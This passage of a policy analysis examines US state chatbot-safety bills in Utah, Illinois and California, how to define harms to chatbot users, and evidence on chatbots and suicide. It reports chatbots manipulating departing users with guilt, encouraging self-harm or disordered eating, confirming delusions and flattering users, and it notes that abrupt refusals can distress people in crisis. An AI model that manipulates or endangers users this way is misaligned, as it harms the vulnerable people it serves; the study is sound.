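
Adults are the other large omission. Jonathan Gavalas was 36, so his death could not have been a child safety incident, whatever its cause. All four premises apply to him as well as to a 14-year-old, because Google's systems processed his conversations too and Google could have changed what Gemini did. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would protect all users and treat chatbots as products, like chargers or airbags. But a law limited to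 minors is easier to defend politically, and in 2026 it may also have had an advantage in Washington.

### The White House and Utah's HB 286

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge some of them in court, and it called for proposals for a federal law that would override many others. Section 8(b) told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children. But *White House AI Policy Update*, from the law firm Mintz, explains that this exception does not cover every law that invokes children's safety. The administration also remains free to oppose state laws that it considers onerous.

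Utah's HB 286 soon showed that the exception offered little protection. Its sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, had combined catastrophic risk and child safety in one bill. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and those with a covered chatbot to have a child protection plan as well. Birch and Character.AI would have been exempt. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

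In a letter dated 12 February 2026, the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reason. Axios' *Scoop* reports that White House officials had also urged Fiefia in several conversations not to move the bill forward, and offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Axios notes that the bill resembles California's law, which the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had criticised for contributing to a patchwork of state rules.

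Fiefia defended the bill on the House floor by telling the story of a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine. Fiefia said the company had rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols, an allegation no court has ruled on. The House majority leader then moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for setting it aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*.

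House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states making rules on national security. Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* also quotes him promising that the House would "for sure" move forward with Fiefia's other bill, on companion chatbots. Bereaved parents in the group ParentsRISE! replied that HB 286 was "the bare minimum" and would not tell companies how to develop their systems.

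Schultz's explanation suggests that the frontier half of HB 286 was the main problem, and that a plan for chatbots alone might have survived. This is uncertain, though, because the companion chatbot bill failed too. It passed the House 68 to 1 but lost in the Senate 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to Better Utah, which tracks the state's legislation. The White House letter addressed only HB 286, so it does not readily explain the companion bill's defeat.

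### How Illinois divided the subject

The combined bill stalled in Illinois as well. The House sent HB 4705 back to its Rules Committee on 27 March. Ten more representatives signed on as sponsors in May, but the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) records no further progress.

SB 3261, a Senate version with the same revenue thresholds, had a hearing in April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reports that the trade group TechNet warned against a patchwork of state laws, and that its representative thought Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" that some companies would leave. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supports AI safety legislation, testified about both kinds of risk that the bill combined. He told the senators that at least seven families had sued after losing children to suicide, and he cited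 the companies' own findings that their models might help novices build biological weapons.

In May, Illinois Senate Democrats addressed frontier developers in one bill, SB 315, and chatbots designed for social or emotional interaction in another, SB 316 (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). Both bills passed committee unanimously, and a representative of Anthropic testified in favour of SB 315. OpenAI also endorsed the approach. SB 315 has nearly the same definitions as the California and New York laws, which OpenAI regards as the basis for a de facto national standard (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

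Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers in three large states will thus face similar rules about catastrophes. SB 315 does not include HB 4705's child protection plan. The frontier provisions were probably easier to pass because they affect few companies, two of the largest supported them, and legislators could copy definitions that other states had negotiated.

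### Lobbying over which chatbots count

Definitions in chatbot bills are less settled, so companies have more room to influence who is covered. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho resembled a recent Oregon law. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots built into another service. That could exempt popular chatbots from Meta and Google, which place theirs inside social networks, search and email. HB 4705 has no such exemption, so a chatbot inside a messaging app would be covered if it met the bill's other conditions.

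The six bills also narrowed the rules for minors. Hawaii's bill would have applied some duties only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, and Arizona's only to minors who held an account. Under these limits, a company could ignore strong hints that a user without an account was 13. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that even Hawaii's standard could push companies into checking ages or collecting too much data. Both concerns are reasonable, and a provider cannot give children special protection without some way of estimating who is a child.

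Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording suggests some coordination but does not establish that Google wrote the exemptions. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about this. In September, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026, for NPR) reported that technology companies were still seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products.

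Companies also reasonably object that some definitions are too broad. NetChoice argued that SB 316's definition of an AI companion would include business software unrelated to the bill's purpose. Another proposal before the Illinois General Assembly would presume that an app is a companion if it remembers past conversations with a user and draws on them in later replies. A coding assistant that remembers a user's preferred programming language could meet that test. An exemption for tools that handle only a narrow task would exclude the coding assistant, but exempting every chatbot inside a larger service would also exclude products that teenagers use for companionship.

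## What counts as harm to a chatbot user

A chatbot law has to define both which chatbots it covers and which harms their providers must prevent. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a response by business groups to a California bill about children and companion chatbots, describes defining these harms as perhaps one of the most important and difficult tasks ahead. Suicide is plainly a harm, but a nightly talk with a simulated friend is harder to classify because it might comfort one person and isolate another, and the two transcripts could look much the same.

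### The main harms

A chatbot can contribute to suicide or self-harm by encouraging it or by failing to respond when a user describes suicidal thoughts. Encouragement can be indirect, as when Sewell Setzer and a chatbot character talked about him coming home in their last exchange.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. A chatbot can confirm a delusion by agreeing with it, or elaborate it by adding details, such as a reason the neighbours might be spying. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts of harm that users and people close to them had sent to a support group. In the 102 accounts that seemed to describe delusions, the most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Some users in the 185 accounts had also become isolated or lost relationships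 or jobs. The accounts are self-selected and unverified, so they illustrate the harm without showing how common it is.

For a safety plan, emotional reliance means attachment to a chatbot that causes distress or displaces relationships, obligations or care. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, to mean any use of AI for emotional support. They call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy, and they distinguish overreliance from the harm that may follow. Of the conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, 63% contained behaviour related to overreliance but only 11% contained observable harm. Some of that behaviour, such as sharing private details, is ordinary in friendships. A plan that treated all behaviour related to overreliance as harm would mostly flag users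 whose conversations showed no observable harm.

Sexual or romantic exchanges can harm a minor through one explicit reply or through a gradual change in the relationship. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill, defines grooming by a chatbot as a pattern of escalating intimacy, boundary-testing or sexualised conversation. The pattern must result in emotional dependency and either isolate the minor from trusted adults or wear down the minor's boundaries, so a single message cannot meet the definition.

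Chatbots can also promote disordered eating. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) collects reported cases. In one, a chatbot affirmed a user's distorted body image, recommended extreme dieting and discouraged the user from seeking help. In another, a chatbot encouraged aggression and undermined a user's trust in their parents. Violence towards others is unusual among these harms because the victim may never have used the chatbot. HB 4705, the Illinois bill, covers bodily injury only to the minor in the conversation, so it would generally not cover a classmate whom that minor attacked.

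A chatbot displaces professional care when someone relies on it instead of a clinician they need and could see. It might advise against an appointment, or seem good enough that the person doesn't book one. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) warns of "therapeutic misconceptions", in which users overestimate what a chatbot can do. Someone who couldn't see a therapist anyway gives up no care by using a chatbot, though bad advice could still hurt them.

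### Output, design and failure to help

Each of these harms can come from what a chatbot writes, how the company designed it, or a response it fails to give. Harmful output is a reply that is dangerous in itself, such as one praising a user for not eating. A filter may be able to block it.

Harmful design makes harm more likely across many conversations, even when no single reply looks dangerous. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. An AI model played users who chatted briefly on six popular apps and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app's reply was manipulative, typically using guilt ("You're leaving already?") or hinting that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after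 the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment.

Ten extra minutes is a small harm. But people who exchange more messages are more likely to say goodbye before leaving, so the tactic may reach the heaviest users most often. Some of them may already be losing sleep.

A chatbot fails to help when it responds inadequately to a danger revealed in the conversation. It might change the subject, or show a crisis line number and then resume the role-play. This can result from a design decision, such as an instruction never to break character. Sycophancy also spans these types of harm, since it comes from training and appears in the chatbot's replies. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses the cause by forbidding companies to optimise chatbots for agreeability, engagement or session length when minors use them.

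### The human-conduct test

The child safety test in HB 4705, from the Illinois General Assembly, is whether a human who did what the chatbot did would have intentionally or recklessly caused bodily injury or severe emotional distress. For example, if a chatbot tells a 15-year-old who feels worthless that nobody would miss them, the test is applied as if a person had said it.

This comparison avoids the question of whether a language model can intend anything, and it uses concepts that judges already know. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Carelessly failing to notice the risk is negligence, which would not be enough here. Courts generally reserve the term "severe emotional distress" for suffering that no reasonable person could endure.

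The bill does not specify how much the imaginary human knows, which could decide many cases. In Sewell's case, answering his last message as the character did might have been reckless only for someone who remembered the earlier months of conversation. It seems fairer to assume the human knows whatever the product's memory contains, because the provider chose to store it.

The bill also doesn't specify whether the human is a stranger or someone with a professional duty, such as a therapist. A stranger generally has no legal duty to rescue anyone, but a therapist who ignores a patient's suicidal thoughts may well be liable. If judges assume the human is a stranger, the test will cover few failures to help.

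It also fits harmful design poorly. A friend who sulks when you go home is tiresome but hardly reckless, but a chatbot designed to react the same way can do this to millions of people at any hour of the night.

An adult who has a sexual conversation with a 14-year-old may be committing a crime whether or not the child suffers severe distress. Under HB 4705, the same conversation with a chatbot would count as harm only if it risked bodily injury or severe distress. The bill applies the human standard of fault to chatbots, but it leaves out some of the rules that protect children from adults.

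### Foreseeable effects and listed behaviour

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. The final text (CalMatters, 2026) requires providers that allow children to use their companion chatbots to assess the risk of several "covered harms" to those children. These include reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, "severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

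A test based on effects can cover harms that nobody thought to list. If a chatbot keeps confirming a teenager's belief that the neighbours are spying, its provider could foresee severe distress even though every reply is polite. But the test is vague, because among millions of users almost any bad reaction is foreseeable in somebody. The phrase "a reasonable child" narrows the test, but it might exclude distress that only unusually vulnerable children would feel, and they need a plan most. This limit does not apply to physical harm such as self-harm.

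The final law covers psychological harm only if it is both severe and reasonably foreseeable. The version that CalChamber criticised in April covered harm that was "severe *or* reasonably foreseeable", so foreseeable harm could have counted however mild it was. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed a severity threshold, asking whether toymakers should be free to cause children non-severe burns. The analogy works well for moderate harm that lasts, such as months of poor sleep, but less well for a brief upset, which any honest conversation can cause.

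SB 1119 also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that providers must take reasonable measures to prevent when a child uses the chatbot. These include encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or harm to others, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and discouraging the child from taking breaks or telling a suitable adult about a health concern. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* similarly restricts simulated feelings, simulated relationships and nudges to return for companionship.

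A provider can test for listed behaviour before anyone gets hurt. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) recommend a similar approach to monitoring. They argue that psychological harm depends on the user and can build up over many conversations, while the chatbot's words are easier to observe and control. They list eight behaviours, including claiming emotions, reinforcing attachment and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. They treat these as risk factors and do not take any single instance as proof of harm, so a law that fined every instance would go further than their argument supports.

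Lists also have gaps. None of California's 14 items mentions delusions. The items on consciousness and excessive flattery would help in some cases, but a chatbot could confirm the belief about the neighbours in a way that neither item covers.

### Five hard examples

The tests produce different results in less obvious cases. Some of the cases below involve adults, so the comparison assumes that legislators have extended the tests to adults.

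If a novelist asks for help with a chapter in which a character contemplates suicide, a human editor who helped would not be reckless, because the most foreseeable effect is a better chapter. A rule about content is more likely to prevent such help. One section of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to companion chatbot users of every age and requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Read literally, that could include the chapter. The additional protocol for children concerns only statements that promote such content, so only the broader wording applies to adults.

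Exempting all fiction would be a mistake, though, because Sewell's conversations were also role-play. Little research helps distinguish harmless fiction from harmful role-play. Akpinar and colleagues left out requests for creative writing, and Nguyen and colleagues removed transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories. A sensible plan would allow the chapter but have the system check for signs that the writer is describing themselves.

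A man might talk every evening to a chatbot that imitates his dead mother. He knows it is a chatbot, sleeps well and goes to work. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, he shows reliance but not overreliance, and the conversations don't obviously cause him severe distress. If California's list applied to him, it would still rule out much of the product, because a convincing imitation of his mother expresses emotions and claims to know him.

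The more foreseeable danger is that he loses her again because the provider changes or withdraws the companion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) includes grief over such losses in its classification of harms, which is drawn from social media comments. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. The safety plan should therefore explain how the provider would change or close the service.

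The third user feels less lonely since she began using a companion chatbot, but she has stopped seeing her friends. Her mood has improved, so she is nowhere near a threshold of severe distress. If the chatbot told her that it understood her better than her friends did, a list like Akpinar and colleagues' would probably cover that. If it only listened, it would do little that fails the human-conduct test or appears on the lists. The provider may not know that she has stopped seeing her friends. Nguyen and colleagues tried three language models as detectors, and none caught the few messages in which users suggested that they had no need to talk to other people. Depression may also have made her withdraw, and the chatbot may be helping. A proportionate response would be for the chatbot to ask about her friends now and then and encourage her to see them.

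If a teenager confides only in a chatbot, it matters how that came about. A chatbot that drew the teenager away from family and friends could meet the Future of Life Institute's definition of grooming. But if the teenager was already alone, perhaps because of abuse at home, the chatbot may be the only place they will mention the abuse. SB 1119 makes some allowance for such cases. It requires providers to try to prevent chatbots from encouraging emotional reliance, but still lets chatbots give children information about abuse. When suicide seems imminent, the provider can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent.

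Even a good referral can hurt a user. After a chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, one adult in Nguyen and colleagues' study expressed despair because she couldn't afford one.

The last example is a chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as a user mentions suicide. Most lists of forbidden output would not rule this out, especially if the chatbot first displays a crisis line number. Yet hanging up on a suicidal friend would seem callous, and a user with nobody else to talk to could foreseeably feel rejected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) points out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, although this may not be equally true of talking to a chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) also cites evidence that abrupt refusals can cause distress.

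Continuing as before is not safe either, and the Raines' lawyers criticise OpenAI for never ending their son's conversations. Of the three tests, the one based on effects is the most likely to make a provider compare these dangers.

### Whether adults who choose a companion need protection

Adults may choose friends, religions and pastimes that other people consider bad for them. The autonomy argument is that choosing a companion chatbot deserves the same respect. Nguyen and colleagues ask who should decide when reliance becomes a problem, and they warn that labeling it as one can reflect assumptions about how people ought to seek support and intimacy. This matters most for people who have few other sources of support. A mistaken intervention could disrupt a relationship that helps someone, and software can detect reliance only by monitoring very private conversations. Nguyen and colleagues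 conclude that more intrusive interventions need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify drastic ones.

CalChamber objected more narrowly that a bill with "children's safety" in its title should not impose new duties towards adults unless it spells out those duties much more clearly. This is a reasonable point about drafting, but it is irrelevant to whether adults suffer harm.

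The vulnerability argument starts from evidence that chatbots can harm adults as well as minors. EPIC's model bill covers everyone because recent lawsuits describe devastating harm to people of all ages. S. 4199, a bill before the U.S. Congress, includes a finding that chatbots may pose risks for all users, though minors are more susceptible. The median age in Morrin and colleagues' accounts was 35, and only 13 of the 185 people were identified as under 18.

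Adults can also become vulnerable after they choose to use a chatbot. Someone who is well when they download a companion app may later become manic or delusional and be unable to recognise it. About 41% of the accounts described this loss of insight. A person's earlier decision to use the app is little evidence of whether they would want it to confirm their delusions.

A user's choice also counts for less when the product is designed to override it. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept ordinary adults chatting after they had decided to leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats mental health as a matter of autonomy because it affects people's ability to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values.

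The two arguments therefore conflict less than they appear to. Adults can still have a companion chatbot if rules forbid it from guilt-tripping users who leave and require it to respond properly in a crisis. A daily time limit or a ban on simulated romance is much harder to justify for adults, because it takes away something they knowingly chose.

California gives children more protection than adults. Providers must have a basic suicide protocol for users of all ages, and must tell any user that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. The 14 listed behaviours concern only children, so SB 1119 doesn't protect adults from chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye. But a provider that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's safeguards to everyone. An adult who wants a chatbot partner may therefore need a provider that checks ages.

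## Evidence on suicide and self-harm

A provider can estimate from its own logs how many users seem to be in danger of suicide or self-harm, but finding out whether the chatbot caused that danger is much harder.

### OpenAI's estimates of users at risk

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week.

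| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | People, at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

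ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The last column is only a rough projection, because it applies year-old shares to the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, a total that may cover more than ChatGPT.

The rows overlap, since one person can show more than one sign. At 800 million users, between 1.2 million and 3 million people could show at least one sign in a given week. The weekly share is also consistent with a wide range of yearly totals for suicidal planning or intent, from 1.2 million people if the same people had such conversations every week to about 62 million if they were different people each week.

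To classify conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what distress looks like in a chat. Outside mental health and safety experts reviewed the definitions, and the company's detection system flagged conversations that seemed to match them. The guide for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment.

When a detector looks for something rare, many of its flags can be wrong even if it is a good detector. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users express suicidal plans or intent, and that a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so roughly two in five flags would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a rare disease. But its announcement includes no error rates, so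 outsiders can't correct the estimate.

The system must also miss people, because the 0.15% figure covers only explicit indicators and leaves out anyone who hints at what they are planning. Trained professionals also miss people. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

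No newer estimate seems to have replaced these. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and researchers were still relying on the 0.15% figure in November. DT Next's opinion article *Moral hazard* criticizes OpenAI for leaving out historical comparisons that would show whether things were improving, and calls for regular reports, perhaps every quarter. Regular figures would help only if OpenAI kept its definitions stable or recalculated the old figures, and the company warns that future measurements may not be comparable.

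Anthropic used an automated tool to study conversations in which people sought advice, coaching or companionship from Claude, and found that users typically sounded more positive towards the end. This is mildly reassuring, but the finding describes only the mood people expressed during a chat, and someone who sounds calmer by the end can still be in danger hours later.

### The base rate

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 after adjusting for age, according to *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) from the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). If OpenAI's products had no effect on suicide, a rate of 9 per 100,000 would mean 108,000 suicides a year among its 1.2 billion users, or about 300 a day.

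The true number depends on who the users are, including where they live and how old they are. Regional rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to UN News (2025), which would give between 48,000 and 138,000 deaths. No plausible adjustment would bring the number near zero.

Nobody knows how many of these people would have turned to a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes even the rate at which people intend to seek such help from a chatbot as unknown. If only one in 100 had done so, about 1,080 people a year would leave behind a log of discussing suicide with a chatbot, even though the chatbot had no effect on their death. A few dozen lawsuits, or even several hundred, therefore can't show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

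A chat log may still be good evidence about a particular death. If a chatbot urged someone to act and they did so minutes later, the base rate of suicide is no reason to dismiss that evidence. But because of the base rate, the number of such cases does not measure chatbots' effect on the population.

Comparing the known cases with the 108,000 expected deaths also doesn't show that the danger is tiny, because the calculation of expected deaths assumes that chatbots have no effect. If chatbots raised their users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year. That increase would be hard to notice in the statistics, since the world rate fell by about the same proportion between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even if the overall effect were zero, chatbots could have caused thousands of deaths and prevented thousands of others.

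WHO's *Suicide data* suggests that there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. At the base rate, and assuming 20 attempts per death, there would be about 2.2 million attempts a year among 1.2 billion people, or about 42,000 a week. Even if OpenAI's system had flagged a conversation with everyone who then attempted suicide, they would make up only about 2% of the 1.8 million people in the table's weekly figure for OpenAI. Most people a provider identifies as at risk will not attempt suicide that week, and a crisis protocol has to suit them as well.

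### Case collections and surveys

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news stories, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most common outcome. In at least three suicides or attempts, relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, the review covered 36 cases, and a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes involved adolescents. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, but journalists are also more likely to report a teenager's death.

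Like doctors' early reports about a new drug, collections of this kind show what might go wrong and what to study, but not how often harm occurs. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed are self-selected. So are the 2,428 Reddit posts that Zhu and colleagues studied, because they came from two forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction.

Surveys can include people who have no harm to report. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey with the most alarming result. Of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% reported that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported such encouragement more often than older ones.

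These figures are high enough to need checking against real conversations, because a teenager might count a villain's line in a role-play, or a clumsy answer to a question about self-harm, as encouragement. Even if three quarters of the reports were misunderstandings, more than 3% of adolescents would still have had an experience that every chatbot law is meant to prevent. The survey does not show whether any of them then harmed themselves, and Nagata and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not suggest that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

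The late 2025 poll for Mental Health UK asked adults about both good and bad effects. Of the about 740 people who had used chatbots for their mental health, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Peart and colleagues point out that these percentages differ from OpenAI's. They are much larger partly because they cover a longer period and only people who used chatbots for support, whereas OpenAI's 0.15% covers all users in a single week.

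*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of people at high risk. The researchers surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Each also had a history of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, or emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or a diagnosed condition with recent symptoms or treatment. About half had had suicidal thoughts, so the researchers could compare them with the rest.

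The two groups reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more of almost every drawback. The largest difference was in what the researchers call harm-facilitating behaviour, in which the chatbot normalised something harmful, discouraged the user from talking to other people or reinforced an ungrounded belief. This difference was 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.86), which researchers usually call medium-sized. The difference in reliance was 0.47 standard deviations. Overall, 54% of participants had experienced at least one harm-facilitating behaviour, including 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year.

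Heavy use doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since people who used chatbots more often for support were no more likely to report these behaviours. The content of the conversations might explain it, because a chatbot has no opportunity to normalise self-harm if the user never mentions it. Depression may also change how people interpret or remember a reply. The study therefore supports testing chatbots on the conversations that suicidal people actually have, but it can't show that the replies made anyone more suicidal. It included only people who had used a chatbot for support, so it can't compare them with people who hadn't.

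All these surveys share another limitation, which is that people who have died can't answer them.

### Distress that comes before the chatbot

People who use chatbots for support tend to be more distressed than people who don't, but this may be because distress led them to use chatbots, which researchers call reverse causation. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, mostly because they were already ill. Some hospitals are still dangerous, but comparing patients with people at home would not show which ones.

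There is good evidence that this kind of selection occurs. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the survey of 1,009 young Americans, 19.2% of whom had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. The share was 27.7% among those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months and about 17% among the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and location, those who had talked to a physician had 1.89 times the odds of having sought such advice (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). A simple comparison of chatbot users with other young people would therefore show more illness among the users even if the advice were excellent.

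Larger samples have the same problem. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of generative AI had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. If 20% of other people were that depressed, about 25% of daily users would be. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample this large, but the researchers measured AI use and depression at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first. Loneliness, unemployment or insomnia could also increase both.

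Studies that follow people over time can show whether mental health problems or dependence on AI came first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The teenagers' wish for escape and social connection explained part of the link. This is the strongest evidence here for reverse causation, though it concerns dependence, anxiety and depression rather than suicide. An average across many teenagers could also hide serious harm to a few.

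A chatbot can worsen distress that already exists, and Nagata and colleagues think the relationship between distress and chatbot use may well run in both directions. A history of depression therefore does not settle whether a chatbot's replies contributed to a person's suicide or self-harm.

Selection effects could make chatbots look safer than they are. People who ask a chatbot for help may be more willing to accept help than people who tell nobody. Severely depressed people may also stop using apps, so a study that measures current use would count them as non-users.

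### People who say a chatbot helped

Chatbots may also have prevented harm. In the Mental Health UK poll, 66% of those who used them for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis, about twice the share who said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The difference between those two shares doesn't measure the net benefit, because a potential crisis might be a panic attack, and users can't know what would have happened if they had phoned a friend instead.

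Varadarajan and colleagues found that, of the 107 participants who considered it very or extremely important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said AI helped with this often or almost every time. Delaying action on such urges matters because suicidal crises often pass. Among the 98 participants who answered a question about delay, those whose chatbots had helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to report it (correlation 0.39, after adjusting for distress, recent suicidal thoughts and amount of AI use). But people who are able to organise their thoughts may also be better at waiting, which could explain the correlation.

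Participants' reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain why it might reach people other services miss. Most were already receiving therapy or medication, but 62% did not want to burden or worry another person, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared that nobody would look after him if she or he were admitted to hospital.

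It is less clear that chatbots lead people to other help. In the same survey, 89% said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, but the researchers found no detectable link between such suggestions and contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), so a useful or harmful effect remains possible. Half the participants were already in therapy and may not have needed the suggestion. Participants whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person.

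The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line that a chatbot had recommended, and some found the referral distressing. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message, so they have an interest in how chatbots compare. They acknowledge, however, that while text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term, there is not enough evidence that these services reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young people. A chatbot provider would therefore struggle to show that its referrals save lives, even if it made them without error.

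### How to separate cause from selection

Zuromski and colleagues found no studies that followed young people over time to learn how chatbots affect their suicide risk or use of care. Most studies instead test chatbots' replies to invented users. For example, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Such simulations can reveal a dangerous reply, but not what a real person would do after reading it.

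A randomised trial is the most direct way to rule out selection, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. Peart and colleagues note that researchers have run trials of AI assistants with 981 people over four weeks and 1,364 over three. Both were too small and short to measure an effect on deaths. At the world suicide rate, one would expect about 0.007 suicides among 1,364 people in three weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in suicides over a year, a trial would need nearly five million people in each group. If attempts were 20 times as common as deaths, a trial measuring attempts instead would still need about 240,000 in each group.

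Only the largest providers have that many users, and they can't ethically assign anyone to a chatbot they believe is dangerous. They could compare two versions they have good reason to think are safe, such as one that recommends a crisis line and one that also helps the user write to a friend. That would show which version works better, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

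A new ChatGPT feature offers a similar opportunity. In May 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, which lets adults name someone the company may notify if its systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI could invite a random half of eligible users to sign up a few months before the others. Both halves would contain the same mix of ill and healthy people, so any later difference between them would be due to the invitation.

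A large cohort study is probably the most practical way to measure the overall effect of chatbots. Researchers would measure participants' suicidal thoughts, loneliness and treatment before they began using chatbots for support, then follow them for several years with their permission. Comparing each person's periods of heavier and lighter use would control for stable differences between people, such as childhood trauma. An event such as a job loss could still bias the results if it increased both chatbot use and despair.

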